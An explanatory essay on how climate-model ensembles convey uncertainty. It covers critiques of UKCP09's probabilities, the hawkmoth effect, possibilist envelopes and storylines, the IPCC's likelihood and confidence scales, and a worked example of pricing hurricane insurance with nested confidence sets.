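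Another objection concerns the probabilities that the team gave to the parameter values at the start. Even if a modeller treats all values in a range as equally likely, the result depends on how the modeller describes the process. For example, climate models include a parameter for the speed at which ice falls out of clouds. A modeller could equally well use the time that ice stays in a cloud, which is inversely proportional to the speed. Suppose that the speed is between 1 and 4 units, so that the time is between 1/4 and 1. The chance that the speed is below 2 is one in three if all speeds are equally likely, but two in three if all times are equally likely.

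Murphy and colleagues tried two alternatives, a flat distribution over the whole expert range and another over a range 15 percent wider, and found that the projections changed only modestly. Frigg and colleagues point out that both are close to the original and that the developers did not try the kind of distribution that the ice example would produce. The tests are therefore reassuring only about small changes to the starting assumption.

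Their objection that UKCP09 neither sampled the uncertainty about the starting state nor reflected its effect is less convincing. The developers included internal variability both in the emulator's error and in the error of converting equilibrium changes into changes for particular dates, though it is reasonable to doubt that they measured it accurately with so few runs.

### The developers' caveats and defence

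Murphy and colleagues, who developed the projections, had acknowledged the main weakness themselves. They write that no technique can sample errors from processes missing from all models, and that their estimate of the discrepancy is probably a lower bound. They have moderate confidence in projections for whole continents, and call those for 25 km cells "indicative" to the extent that they reflect large-scale changes modified by local features such as mountains and coasts. They also expect later projections to revise the probabilities, especially at the 10 and 90 percent levels.

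Murphy and colleagues ran one check on the discrepancy. They took the version of HadSM3 that best matched the observed climate and divided its squared errors by the squared errors they had expected. If their estimates had been about right, the average ratio should have been close to 1. It was about 0.3, so the errors were only a little over half as large as expected. Shared errors had evidently not made the estimated discrepancy too small for the past climate. But the check is lenient because it used the best-fitting version, and, as they acknowledge, it doesn't guarantee anything about the future.

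The developers' other defence was practical. Planners already depend on projections of population, technology and the economy, all of which rest on doubtful assumptions, and the developers believed that their climate projections were at least as robust. Some adaptation decisions also cannot wait for better models. Murphy and colleagues noted that model projections of future UK rainfall differed as much in 2009 as they had seven years earlier, so waiting a few years would not necessarily have helped.

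Frigg and colleagues answer that the best available tool may still not be good enough to use. A planner who trusts a precise but misplaced distribution may adapt to the wrong climate, and large revisions later could damage trust in scientific advice. When an anonymous reviewer of their paper suggested that the projections were never meant for direct use in decisions, Frigg and colleagues replied that UKCP09's own worked examples applied them to flood management, forestry and the risk of overheating in buildings. They grant that the scientists were in a difficult position, because the project had committed to these outputs before the scientific literature contained a workable method.

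Both sides agree that the probabilities depend on the models, but they disagree about whether the probabilities are good enough to act on. The answer depends partly on the decision. An engineer who designs a drain for the 90 percent level of winter rainfall needs that figure to be right, and it is one of those the developers most expected to change. Someone deciding whether a new hospital needs protection from hotter summers mainly needs to know that summers will get hotter, a conclusion that depends much less on the details of the discrepancy term.

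### Can a small structural error ruin a forecast?

The argument so far does not show that the shared errors are large. In *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models*, Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2013) argue that even small errors can do harm, because in nonlinear models, where effects are not proportional to their causes, assumptions close to the truth can still lead to results far from it.

The demonstration is an experiment that Frigg and Smith published with Bradley and Du in 2014. It concerns the fish in an imaginary pond. If x is this year's population as a share of the largest possible one, the forecaster's model for next year is the logistic map:

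x_next = 4x(1 − x)

The real population follows a slightly different equation:

x_next = 0.9 × 4x(1 − x) + 0.1 × (16/5) × x(1 − 2x² + x³)

If L is the model's result for next year, the true equation simplifies to L − 0.02 × L(1 − L). The product L(1 − L) is at most 0.25, so the model is wrong by at most 0.005 in a single step.

The experiment followed a distribution of possible starting populations, as an ensemble forecast does, and compared how it changed under the two equations. For example, if the forecaster knows that the population starts between 0.3000 and 0.3001, the model predicts that it will be between 0.448 and 0.475 after eight steps. The true range is 0.345 to 0.372, so the predicted range excludes every possible outcome. Measuring the starting population more precisely would narrow the predicted range, but it would still be wrong.

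Philosophers call this the hawkmoth effect, after the better-known butterfly effect, in which a tiny error in the starting state ruins the forecast. An initial-condition ensemble can represent the butterfly effect, but not the hawkmoth effect in the pond example, because every member would use the same wrong equation.

Winsberg and Goodwin objected in 2016 that an example like this cannot show that climate projections fail in the same way. A structural error may ruin one forecast and barely affect another, depending on the kind of error, the quantity being forecast and how far ahead the forecast extends.

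The pond example gives some support to their view. A projection for the 2080s describes 30-year averages, not the weather on a particular day. The pond's long-run average population is 0.5 under the model and about 0.4975 under the true equation, so the error that makes the forecast for the eighth step useless changes the long-run average by only half a percent.

A small change in a model's equations can sometimes alter its long-run behaviour too. If the 4 in the logistic map is replaced by 3.83, the population settles into a cycle of three repeating values, whereas with 3.82 it keeps varying irregularly. Climate projections also depend on the response to rising greenhouse gases, which a model may get wrong even if its long-run averages for today's climate are accurate.

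In 2019 Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg challenged the idea that the hawkmoth effect is as general as the butterfly effect. Part of this debate concerns structural stability, a mathematical property that Lam analysed in relation to climate models in 2021. A system is structurally stable if any sufficiently small change to its equations preserves the overall pattern of its behaviour. More exactly, one must be able to match the paths of the old system with those of the new one by continuously stretching and squeezing the range of values.

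Structural stability is a poor guide to forecast quality. The two pond equations have the same overall pattern in this sense, yet their forecasts separate within eight steps. If a system is not structurally stable, that means only that some small change to it would alter the pattern. The alteration might affect a quantity that no planner cares about, or take a thousand years to show.

Nearly correct equations do not guarantee good probabilities, so it is not enough to defend a projection by saying that the model's physics is approximately right. This does not establish that climate projections are misleading, which takes evidence about a particular model, quantity and period, such as the evidence about snow in Scotland or blocking over Europe. The case against UKCP09's local probabilities rests on errors that the models share, which could be large, and does not depend on the hawkmoth effect.

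### What UKCP18 changed

The Met Office's 2018 projections, UKCP18, updated the probabilities with newer models and observations but kept the basic method, which uses differences between models as a proxy for structural error. The central objection to UKCP09 therefore applies to the new probabilities too.

The larger change was in what users received alongside the probabilistic projections. UKCP18 includes 28 global simulations with cells about 60 km across, 15 from versions of a newer Met Office model and 13 from models built at other centres. It also has regional simulations with 12 km cells, and later added some with 2.2 km cells. None of these has a probability attached, but each is a physically consistent account of the weather across the whole country. A water company can use one to see whether several reservoirs would run low in the same summer, which it can't work out from separate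 probabilities for each grid cell. UKCP09 had offered eleven regional simulations of this kind, but all came from the Met Office's own models.

Smaller grid cells help a regional model represent hills, coasts and heavy showers better, but the model still takes its large-scale weather from a global one. The Hoskins review of UKCP09, which Frigg and colleagues quote, warned that no downscaling or statistical procedure can make up for errors in the global model, such as errors in simulating blocking.

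## Reading spread as a range of possibilities

UKCP18's global simulations come without probabilities, but a planner can still treat each one as something that could happen. On this view, which philosophers call possibilism, an ensemble shows which outcomes to take seriously but not how likely they are. If forty models project drier summers and one projects wetter summers, the planner treats both as possible and doesn't infer the odds of either from the number of models that project it.

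### The non-discountable envelope

In the slides of a talk, *My Climate Risk Interdisciplinary Learning Group* (2024), the climate scientist David Stainforth calls the range across a set of credible simulations a "non-discountable envelope". Scientists have no good reason to dismiss any outcome inside the envelope, so people making plans should not dismiss it either. Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, describe such a range as "a lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty". The maximum range would contain every outcome that scientists cannot exclude. Nobody can calculate it, because nobody can list all the models that someone might reasonably build. But it must include what credible models have already produced, so it is at least as wide as the envelope.

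For example, across 408 versions of one climate model, the effect of doubling carbon dioxide on winter rainfall around the Mediterranean ranged from a 28 percent fall to a 20 percent rise. A water manager who treats this range as a range of possibilities has to consider both extremes, and possibly changes beyond them.

Adding models can widen the envelope, but agreement among them does not narrow it. Suppose scientists add 95 models to the five that omit a feedback, and every new model gives a climate sensitivity of 3.0 °C. The standard deviation falls from 0.32 to 0.06 °C, and a fitted 5 to 95% range shrinks to 2.9–3.1 °C. The envelope remains 2.6–3.4 °C because the new results give no reason to reject the old ones. If someone builds a model that includes the feedback and gets 3.7 °C, the envelope widens to 2.6–3.7 °C.

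The range narrows only if scientists find grounds for rejecting a simulation. Stainforth and colleagues (2007) accept as grounds that the result depends mainly on a process the model is by design unable to represent, or that the model is substantially worse than its competitors at simulating many observed quantities. They oppose weighting the remaining models by their fit to observations. If one model is 5 standard errors from an observation and another is 7, they would conclude that neither is realistic rather than place more trust in the first.

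In practice, people often treat an ensemble's spread as an upper bound on the range of possible outcomes, when it is only a lower bound. Katzav, Thompson and colleagues point out in *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections* that the IPCC's 2013 report allowed for outcomes outside the models' range, but researchers who study the effects of climate change typically take their inputs from inside it. Their studies therefore leave out the outcomes that the IPCC had left open.

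### Climateprediction.net

The experiment that most widened the range of possibilities ran on home computers. Members of the public downloaded a climate model from climateprediction.net, and their machines ran it when otherwise idle. More than 90,000 people in over 140 countries had registered by the time Stainforth, Aina and colleagues published the first results in *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response to rising levels of greenhouse gases* (2005). According to openDemocracy, the largest ensemble previously published with a complex climate model had 53 members.

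The first results came from 2,578 simulations. Each computer simulated 15 years to calibrate a simplified ocean, 15 as a control and 15 with doubled carbon dioxide. The simulations differed in their starting states and in six parameters for clouds and rain, such as how fast ice falls and how readily rising air in storm clouds mixes with its surroundings (the entrainment coefficient). Each parameter took two or three values that specialists considered plausible.

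After removing unstable runs and averaging those that differed only in their starting state, the team had 414 versions of the model. They excluded another six because the simplified ocean had made them cool unrealistically. The climate sensitivities of the remaining versions ranged from 1.9 to 11.5 °C, more than twice the range across the models in the IPCC's 2001 report.

Climate sensitivity is related to the strength of the climate's feedbacks by

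sensitivity = F / λ

where F is the extra heat trapped by doubled carbon dioxide, about 3.7 watts per square metre, and λ is the extra heat that the planet loses for each degree of warming. If λ is 1.1, the sensitivity is 3.4 °C. Reducing λ to 0.8 raises it to 4.6 °C, and reducing λ by the same amount again, to 0.5, raises it to 7.4 °C. Several changes that each weaken the loss of heat can therefore combine to give a very high sensitivity. The team tried to predict the combined effects by adding up how much each parameter changed λ on its own. These predictions were systematically too low, so varying one parameter at a time would have given a misleading picture of the extremes.

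The histogram of results should not be read as a probability distribution for the real climate's sensitivity, because its shape depends on which model versions the team included. In the full set, 4.2 percent of versions had a sensitivity above 8 °C. When the team left out every version with a changed entrainment coefficient, none did. When they instead left out every version with a changed threshold for turning cloud into rain, the share rose to 4.9 percent. The results also clustered around 3.4 °C, but that was the standard model's sensitivity, and many of the changes had little effect on it.

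The envelope also depends on the choice of parameters, but adding runs can only widen it and leaving runs out can only narrow it. The share of runs above 8 °C can rise or fall in either case. If one run reaches 9 °C, this model can produce that result, however many other runs the team made.

To check how realistic each version was, the team compared it with observed maps of temperature, air pressure, rainfall and two kinds of heat flow from the ocean. Even the versions with extreme sensitivities had errors within the range of other leading models, so these observations gave no reason to reject them. However, the high values are extrapolated, because each run lasted only 15 years after the doubling of carbon dioxide and the team fitted a curve to estimate the eventual warming. The evidence that later led the IPCC to judge the hottest CMIP6 models too hot also counts against a sensitivity as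 high as 11.5 °C, so scientists may now be able to discount an outcome that they could not discount in 2005.

Climateprediction.net varied six parameters by fairly large amounts. Much smaller changes considerably widened the spread in de Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth's five-equation model of the atmosphere and ocean. The effect could be larger still when a parameter's uncertainty was about as large as its value, as might happen if modellers had tuned it to compensate for a missing process. The range from many runs of one well-tuned model could therefore be much too narrow, though a model this simple can't show by how much.

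### The argument against probabilities

The philosophers Gregor Betz and Joel Katzav argue that scientists should usually describe climate model projections as possibilities. Katzav (2025) makes the fullest case in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*. To attach a probability to a projection, scientists must know what a model's past successes and failures imply about its future accuracy. For most quantities, their main tool for working this out is the models themselves, whose accuracy is in doubt. Katzav concludes that the probabilities are unreliable to an extent that nobody can quantify.

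One of his examples is the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm water north. Models from around 2010 could simulate its collapse this century only if modellers added about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates of the amount that caused past collapses. The real circulation might therefore be much easier to disrupt than the simulated one. At the time, scientists had no well-supported estimate of how this fault affected the projections. A distribution fitted to the models' results would have had the same fault, even if the models simulated twentieth-century temperature well.

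Katzav also argues that a probability cannot distinguish a rare event from a poorly understood one. Scientists can reasonably give a supervolcanic eruption before 2100 a low probability, because they know such eruptions are rare. They know much less about marine ice-cliff instability, a proposed process in which tall cliffs of Antarctic ice collapse under their own weight and expose more cliffs behind them. The evidence is limited and conflicting, and it isn't clear that the process will add substantially to sea level this century. Giving it the same low probability as the eruption would hide how much less scientists know about it.

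Possibility theory is a formal alternative. It gives each outcome a number from 0, for impossible, to 1, for fully possible, and at least one outcome must have a 1. Values in between are for outcomes whose possibility is itself in doubt. The main difference from probability is in how the numbers combine:

possibility of (A or B) = the larger of the possibilities of A and B

Suppose a sea level rise of 1 to 2 m has a possibility of 1 and a rise of more than 2 m has a possibility of 0.3. The possibility of a rise of more than 1 m is then 1, the larger of the two values rather than their sum. For the same reason, if one credible model shows that an outcome is fully possible, agreement from nine others leaves its possibility at 1. This prevents a shared mistake from looking like extra evidence, but it also discards any real evidence the agreement provides.

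The theory also avoids the choice of starting probabilities that troubled UKCP09. In the version Katzav describes, the possibility of a hypothesis h after evidence e is

the smaller of 1 and (possibility of e if h is true) / (possibility of e if h is false)

If an observation is fully possible under a low climate sensitivity but has a possibility of only 0.2 under a high one, making that observation lowers the possibility of a high sensitivity to 0.2 regardless of prior beliefs, though the value of 0.2 still needs justification.

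### Probabilities as a step in longer reasoning

Dethier, who defended agreement among models, also defends probabilities based on them. Dethier's draft paper *Ensembles as Evidence, Not Experts* argues that critics have focused on the probabilities scientists give to policymakers. Scientists also use probabilities in the middle of a calculation, where a range alone would lose information.

He gives the example of working out how much of the observed warming came from greenhouse gases. Each influence on the climate has a "fingerprint". Greenhouse gases, for instance, warm the lower atmosphere and cool the upper atmosphere. Researchers take the fingerprints X₁, X₂ and so on from climate models and fit the equation

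observed change = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + internal variability

where each β measures how strongly its fingerprint appears in the observations. Ordinary regression assumes that the fingerprints are exactly right. If they contain errors, the estimates of β will be wrong too. With a single fingerprint whose random errors have a quarter of the variance of the true pattern, the estimate will be only about 80 percent of the true β on average.

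The differences between models indicate how large these errors may be, and a better regression can allow for the errors. Dethier cites tests on artificial data, where researchers knew the right answer. In those tests, such methods were more accurate than regressions based on one model or on the ensemble average. He argues that using only the average is like rounding in the middle of a calculation. However, the correction covers only errors that differ between models. If every model has the same error in its upper atmosphere, the estimate of β will still be off.

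Dethier also thinks that possibilists are worse placed to deal with extremes. If ten models were a random sample of the possible outcomes, the chance that at least one would fall in the most extreme 5 percent is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

so the ensemble would probably contain no such model. A fitted distribution extends beyond the sample and gives at least a rough estimate of what lies there, whereas a list of the models' results does not.

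In a 2025 paper, Katzav replies to a 2023 article in which, as he presents it, Dethier accused possibilists of distrusting climate models merely because they are idealised. Dethier's argument, on Katzav's account, was that all models are idealised and many are reliable, so critics need a specific reason to distrust each estimate. Katzav answers that he has never argued from idealisation alone. He objects that scientists cannot tell how much the models' known faults matter. He also denies that critics have to proceed case by case, because the models' faults in representing internal variability, clouds and aerosols affect nearly every projection. In his view, anyone who thinks a particular projection escapes these problems has to show why.

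He says that a possibilist is free to draw a curve with long tails, but he rejects the assumption of exchangeability behind those tails. If every model makes the AMOC too stable, the tail of the fitted distribution will not represent the risk of AMOC collapse, however far the tail extends.

Katzav's reply is strongest for projections that nobody can check, such as rainfall in the 2090s. It is weaker against the fingerprint calculation, because researchers can test that method on artificial data and see whether it recovers the right answer. Katzav also doubts the IPCC's estimate of climate sensitivity, which draws on several lines of evidence. He argues that scientists lack the theory to list every hypothesis that might explain the data, but few sciences could meet that standard.

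### What makes an outcome a real possibility

Betz counts an outcome as possible if it is consistent with everything we know. This is stricter than counting every outcome that nobody has ruled out. Under that looser definition, more outcomes would be possible when scientists knew less, and a planner would have to prepare for every outcome that science had not yet studied. Katzav considers Betz's definition unworkable, because any study can use only part of the relevant knowledge, and scientists cannot yet quantify many factors that they know to matter.

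His own definition counts an outcome as possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with knowledge that at least approximately represents the circumstances and mechanisms involved. To establish a possibility, scientists therefore have to show that something like the actual conditions and mechanisms could bring it about.

Katzav illustrates this with the claim that carbon dioxide emissions will delay the next ice age. Very simple models had predicted a delay, but he argues that they were too crude to show even that it was possible. Scientists began to treat the delay as a real possibility when coarse three-dimensional climate models also produced it. By the same standard, a simulated AMOC collapse that needs ten times too much fresh water would do little to show that a real collapse is possible, whereas evidence of a past collapse shows that it is.

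Whether a model version meets the definition depends largely on how "approximately" is read, because the definition gives no standard for how close an approximation has to be. The climateprediction.net versions with very high sensitivities arguably met both conditions in 2005, since they matched the observed climate about as well as other models did. Someone who thought their cloud parameters unrealistic could have disagreed.

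### Storylines

A storyline describes one physically consistent course of events without assigning it a probability. Stainforth quotes a proposal to build one from the European heat wave of 2003. Researchers would simulate the weather pattern that caused it in a detailed weather model, using the sea temperatures and greenhouse gas levels of a warmer world. They would repeat the simulation with several patterns of ocean warming that experts consider plausible. A city could then use the results to assess how hot its streets would become, how long the heat would last and whether its hospitals could cope.

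The storyline method avoids one weakness of UKCP09, its models' poor simulation of blocking, because it takes the weather pattern as given and examines only what effects that pattern would have in a warmer climate. Weather models with cells of about 10 km are well suited to this, because forecasters test them every day. But a storyline doesn't show whether the city should expect such a summer once a decade or once a century. The choice of storyline also matters, since a city that studies only heat waves won't learn whether its drains can handle heavy rain.

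### A range with no upper limit

An envelope gives planners a minimum range to consider, but no maximum. A possibilistic study of sea level by Le Cozannet and others (2017), which Katzav discusses, illustrates the problem. For a very high emissions scenario, the IPCC had put the probability of a rise of 0.52 to 0.98 m by 2100 at 66 percent or more. Le Cozannet and others gave this range a possibility of 1 and other values a possibility of at most 0.34. For the highest conceivable rise, they found estimates of 1.5, 2 and 5 m in the literature. A sea wall designed for 5 m would be a very different project from one designed for 1.5 m.

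Katzav objects that the 0.34 comes simply from subtracting 66 percent from 100, so doubts about the IPCC's probability also apply to the study. He adds that no planner could ignore an outcome with a 34 percent chance, so treating it as less than fully possible makes little sense. But without some such number, the study would have offered even less guidance on how seriously to take a rise of 5 m.

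Possibilities alone may also fail to rank actions. Suppose a town can afford either a reservoir, which prevents £10 million of damage if summers become drier, or a flood wall, which prevents £10 million of damage if winters become wetter. If only one of these changes will happen and both are fully possible, the list of possibilities gives no reason to prefer either project. Katzav acknowledges a related gap in the formal theory, which treats all full possibilities alike even though people often regard one possibility as more remote than another. Some decision rules need no probabilities, but they must rank actions by the size of the losses.

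Some decisions can be made without ranking the possible outcomes by likelihood. In *Climate Envelopes*, Stainforth, Downing and colleagues (2007) propose testing how sensitive a decision is to the range of model results. If a reservoir copes with both a 28 percent fall in winter rainfall and a 20 percent rise, the planner does not need to know the probabilities within that range. If it fails once rainfall drops by 15 percent, the planner at least knows which part of the range to investigate.

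### Finer detail or more varied runs

The envelope can grow only if centres run more simulations, which compete with more detailed models for computing time. Halving the width of the grid cells takes about eight times as much computing, because it creates four times as many columns of air and requires time steps about half as long. A centre could run about a thousand simulations with 100 km cells in the computing time needed for one with 10 km cells.

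Stainforth's 2007 paper *The interpretation and design of ensembles of complex models*, written when CMIP3 was current, reported that most resources went to higher resolution and added complexity. It called for some rebalancing towards ensembles, while supporting both kinds of work. By 2024 Stainforth was more sceptical, saying that pursuing better models was unlikely to be fruitful for now because scientists had not worked out how good a model must be to answer the questions people ask of it.

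The case for more detailed models is that extra runs of the same kind of model cannot reveal an error they all share. A thousand simulations with 100 km cells would all need a formula to approximate storm clouds. With cells of about a kilometre, a model can begin to simulate the largest of these clouds directly, which removes one source of shared error. Finer cells do not fix errors from processes that modellers have left out or do not understand, and a single detailed run does not show how much its results depend on the remaining parameters.

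Greater realism does not necessarily bring the models closer together. Stainforth and colleagues warned in 2007 that it might widen their range, and some of the CMIP6 models that represented clouds in more detail did warm much faster than their predecessors. A planner who postpones a decision until better models narrow the range could therefore wait a long time and end up with a wider one.

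## Confidence as a judgement separate from spread

Scientists can give a probability and, separately, a judgement of how good the evidence for it is. This is more informative than a list of possible outcomes, which doesn't rank them, or a probability alone, which doesn't show how much scientists know. Scientists can't infer the judgement from the spread, because two ensembles can have the same spread even when the evidence for them differs greatly in quality.

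Suppose one ensemble forecasts a town's average temperature next week, and another projects how much its summers will warm by the 2090s. Both have a standard deviation of 1 °C, so a fitted Normal distribution gives each a 16 percent chance of a result more than 1 °C above the ensemble's average. Forecasters have compared the weekly ensemble's forecasts with hundreds of outcomes and found its probabilities reliable. No such comparison is possible yet for the 2090s, and all the models behind that projection share a cloud scheme that may work badly in a warmer climate. The evidence for the weekly probability is therefore much better, even though the two probabilities are equal.

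Bradley, Helgeson and Hill illustrate the distinction with coins in *Climate Change Assessments*. Someone who knows nothing about a coin may put the chance of heads at 50 percent, and so may someone who has seen it land heads in about half of 1,000 tosses, but the second estimate deserves more confidence. An average estimate of 50 percent from a group of experts deserves less confidence if half of them say that heads is certain and half say that it is impossible than if they all say 50 percent.

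It seems reasonable to prefer a bet on the tested coin. Standard expected utility theory, which ranks actions by their probability-weighted results, rules out this preference because both coins have the same probability. Some philosophers accept that consequence. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill quote John Broome, who advises climate policymakers to stick with expected value even without firm probabilities.

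### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC's *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* set out two scales for the Fifth Assessment Report. The likelihood scale gives each term a probability range, so "likely" means at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent and "very unlikely" at most 10 percent. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, with no numbers attached. A team of authors chooses a level by judging the amount, quality and variety of the evidence and how well its sources agree. More evidence and more agreement both raise the level.

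The guidance followed a meeting in July 2010 at which the IPCC tried to make its working groups more consistent. According to an IPCC report on the meeting, the group on physical science had mostly used likelihood, while the group on impacts had combined the two scales.

Authors can give both a likelihood and a confidence level for one finding. In 2013 the IPCC reported with high confidence that climate sensitivity was likely between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, but with only medium confidence that it was very unlikely to exceed 6 °C. If a probability is given without a confidence level, readers should assume the confidence is high or very high.

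Agreement should raise the level less when the sources may share an error, as the five models that omit a feedback do.

### Calling a 90 percent range "likely"

In its 2013 temperature projections, the IPCC allowed for the models' limitations by lowering the probability it assigned to their range. It called the 5 to 95% range of the CMIP5 models "likely" rather than "very likely".

To see how large this allowance was, suppose that the true distribution is Normal with standard deviation σ, has the same centre as the models, and gives the range a probability of exactly 66 percent. The range extends 1.645 model standard deviations (s) to either side of the average. The middle 66 percent of a Normal distribution extends 0.954σ to either side. Therefore

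0.954σ = 1.645s, so σ = 1.72s

If the projected warming range of 1.4 to 3.1 °C is given a probability of 66 percent instead of 90 percent, the standard deviation rises from about 0.52 to 0.89 °C. The chance of more than 3.1 °C of warming rises from 5 to 17 percent, and the new 5 to 95% range is about 0.8 to 3.7 °C. The widening could be smaller, because "likely" means at least 66 percent. At a probability of 80 percent, the standard deviation would be only 1.28 times that of the ensemble.

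Bradley, Frigg and colleagues explain in *Philosophy of Climate science* that the IPCC lowered the likelihoods because even the best ensembles do not systematically explore all the possibilities.

The 66 percent did not come from a calculation. Under the earlier formula for correlated errors, a correlation of 0.75 gives a large ensemble's average a typical error of about 1.7 times the spread. A correlation of 0.75 is higher than the 0.5 implied by exchangeability, so it leaves some room for shared mistakes, but no measurement had shown the correlation to be 0.75.

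For the five models that omit a feedback, the same adjustment would raise the chance of a sensitivity above the true value of 3.7 °C from about 1 percent to about 10 percent. This is an improvement, but the adjustment would have been no larger if the missing feedback had been larger.

Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, think the IPCC should have kept its judgements of likelihood and confidence separate. It could have called the range "very likely" with medium confidence and "likely" with high confidence. Readers would have seen both what the models imply and how far the IPCC's doubts had reduced the likelihood.

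### Stating the chance that the models mislead

Scientists could also estimate the chance that a model is fundamentally flawed for the question at hand. In *Uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy*, Smith and Stern (2011) write that no extrapolation is complete without "a quantitative estimate of the chance of its own irrelevance". They want scientists to give this estimate even if it is subjective, and to state how the chance grows over time, for example from 2020 to 2050 and 2090.

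Suppose the models give an outcome the probability p, and scientists think there is a chance q that the models mislead. If the models are sound, p applies. If they mislead, the outcome could have any probability from 0 to 1. The overall probability therefore lies between

(1 − q)p and (1 − q)p + q

If the models give a flood level a 5 percent chance and q, the chance that the models mislead, is 20 percent, the overall chance is between 4 and 24 percent. The same formula gives one possible reading of the IPCC's adjustment. A model range of 90 percent still has at least a 66 percent chance of containing the real outcome if q is no more than about 27 percent, even if the outcome always falls outside the range when the models mislead.

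An interval from 4 to 24 percent is wide but may still settle a decision. Smith and Stern point out that financial regulation often concerns events with a chance of more than 1 in 200 a year. They suggest asking scientists whether the probability of a climate outcome exceeds such a threshold, which is easier to answer than what the exact probability is. The remaining difficulty is that q has no track record for forecasts of the 2090s.

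### Matching confidence to the stakes

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill asked how to use the IPCC's confidence levels in a decision. They adopted Hill's 2013 model, which represents uncertainty as nested sets of probabilities. For rain tomorrow, the smallest set might run from 40 to 60 percent, a larger one from 30 to 70 percent and the largest from 10 to 90 percent. Because each set contains the smaller ones, a reasonable person should be at least as confident in a wider set as in a narrower one.

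A decision then takes four steps:

1. The decision-maker judges how much is at stake, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. A "cautiousness function" gives the level of confidence that the decision-maker requires for those stakes.
3. The decision-maker takes the narrowest set that has this level of confidence.
4. A decision rule picks an action using the probabilities in that set.

One such rule is maximin expected utility. It scores each action by its lowest expected utility under any probability in the set, then picks the action with the highest score.

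Bradley, Helgeson and Hill compare boarding a bus without a ticket, which carries a small chance of a fine, with building a nuclear plant near a town, which carries a similarly small chance of a catastrophe. If every gain and loss from the plant were exactly 100,000 times larger, expected utility theory would give the same advice in both cases. Under Hill's model, the nuclear decision calls for more confidence and therefore a wider set of probabilities, which may include higher probabilities of an accident.

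The model requires only a ranking of confidence levels, which is all the IPCC provides. "High" confidence is greater than "medium", but the difference has not been quantified. Averaging the probabilities by confidence would require numerical weights, and it would again produce a single probability that doesn't distinguish the tested coin from the untested one.

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill illustrated what the IPCC could report by drawing several distributions for climate sensitivity consistent with its 2013 findings. In their illustration, the chance of exceeding 6 °C was 0 to 10 percent with medium confidence and 0 to 20 percent with high confidence. They found no case in which the IPCC had answered the same question at two confidence levels, and recommended that it start doing so where the evidence allows.

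### Pricing hurricane insurance

In 2016, scientists at an insurance company asked a group of philosophers for help with hurricane insurance, as Roussos, Bradley and Frigg recount in *Environmental Decision-Making under Uncertainty*. Insurers can price car insurance using data on millions of accidents, but the official record of hurricanes striking the Atlantic coast of the United States contains only about 300 storms, a third of them major, from at most 120 years of usable data. Yet the British regulator requires insurers to operate so that they would fail at most once in 200 years. Insurers therefore buy probabilities from firms that simulate hurricanes.

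One leading firm, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), uses 13 models. Some predict landfalls directly from past landfalls, while others predict how many storms will form in the Atlantic and then estimate the share that will reach land. Models of either kind may also include Indian and Pacific Ocean temperatures, which affect the winds that help or hinder Atlantic storms.

The models also differ in how they explain the quiet Atlantic of the 1970s and 1980s. In "shift" models, the lull was part of a natural cycle in sea temperature and could return. In "active baseline" models, it happened because particles in the air, mostly from volcanoes, cooled the ocean. These models include no return to the quiet phase, so they forecast more landfalls. RMS combines all 13 models into a weighted average, giving more weight to those that better predict past hurricane activity.

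Roussos and colleagues work through a simplified case with invented numbers. An insurer sells one contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in 2021. It must hold $100,000 in capital, which costs 5 percent a year. If p is the probability of a strike, the price must exceed

0.05 × $100,000 + p × $100,000 = $5,000 + p × $100,000

Ten models, ordered from best to worst score on past data, estimate p at 0.70, 0.71, 0.68, 0.74, 0.76, 0.61, 0.83, 0.86, 0.91 and 0.92 percent. Their weighted average is 0.72 percent, which gives a minimum price of $5,720. Some insurers distrust such averages and inflate them. Doubling the average raises the price to $6,440, but they have no principled reason to double it rather than, say, increase it by half.

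To form nested sets, the insurer starts with the best model's 0.70 percent and widens the range to include the other models one by one, in order of score. It first plans to require eight models for high confidence. The modellers then say they doubt the eighth model, which they built for a different region. The insurer doesn't want a decision to depend on that model, so it assigns low confidence to ranges that include one to four models, medium confidence to those that include five to eight, and high confidence to those that include nine or ten.

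The narrowest range at each level is then the single value 0.70 percent for low confidence, 0.68 to 0.76 percent for medium and 0.61 to 0.91 percent for high. A higher probability is worse for the insurer, so the maximin rule uses the top of each range. The last column of the table shows the cost of the same capital spread over 20 contracts.

| Basis of the price | Probability used | Minimum price, one contract | Minimum price each, 20 contracts |
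|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.70% | $5,700 | $950 |
| Weighted average | 0.72% | $5,720 | $970 |
| Medium confidence | 0.76% | $5,760 | $1,010 |
| High confidence | 0.91% | $5,910 | $1,160 |
| Doubled average | 1.44% | $6,440 | $1,690 |

The contract is the insurer's whole business, but no lives depend on it, so the insurer puts the stakes at 0.75. Its cautiousness function requires medium confidence for stakes between 0.6 and 0.9, which gives a price of $5,760. With 20 contracts, the medium-confidence price is 4 percent above the averaging price and 40 percent below the doubled price. That comparison is somewhat artificial, because one hurricane could trigger all 20 claims and $100,000 would then pay only one.

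### Nested sets compared with an average

The price of $5,760 is only $40 more than averaging gives, but the two methods treat disagreement between models differently. If all ten models had produced a p of 0.72 percent, averaging would still have given $5,720. The confidence approach would also have given $5,720, at every level, because there would have been no disagreement to allow for.

Averaging also depends heavily on how the insurer scores the models. Statisticians have devised dozens of scoring methods, which can rank the same forecasts differently, and there are few storms to test them on. The confidence approach depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. But if another method had ranked the 0.91 percent model first, even the low-confidence price would have been $5,910.

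If there is a best model but no reliable order for the rest, Roussos and colleagues suggest starting with the best model and adding the others in order of how close their results are to its result. If there is no best model, one option is to fit a Normal distribution to the results and use its middle 50 percent, middle 80 percent and so on as the nested sets. These methods get their ranges from the spread, so someone still has to judge how much confidence each range deserves.

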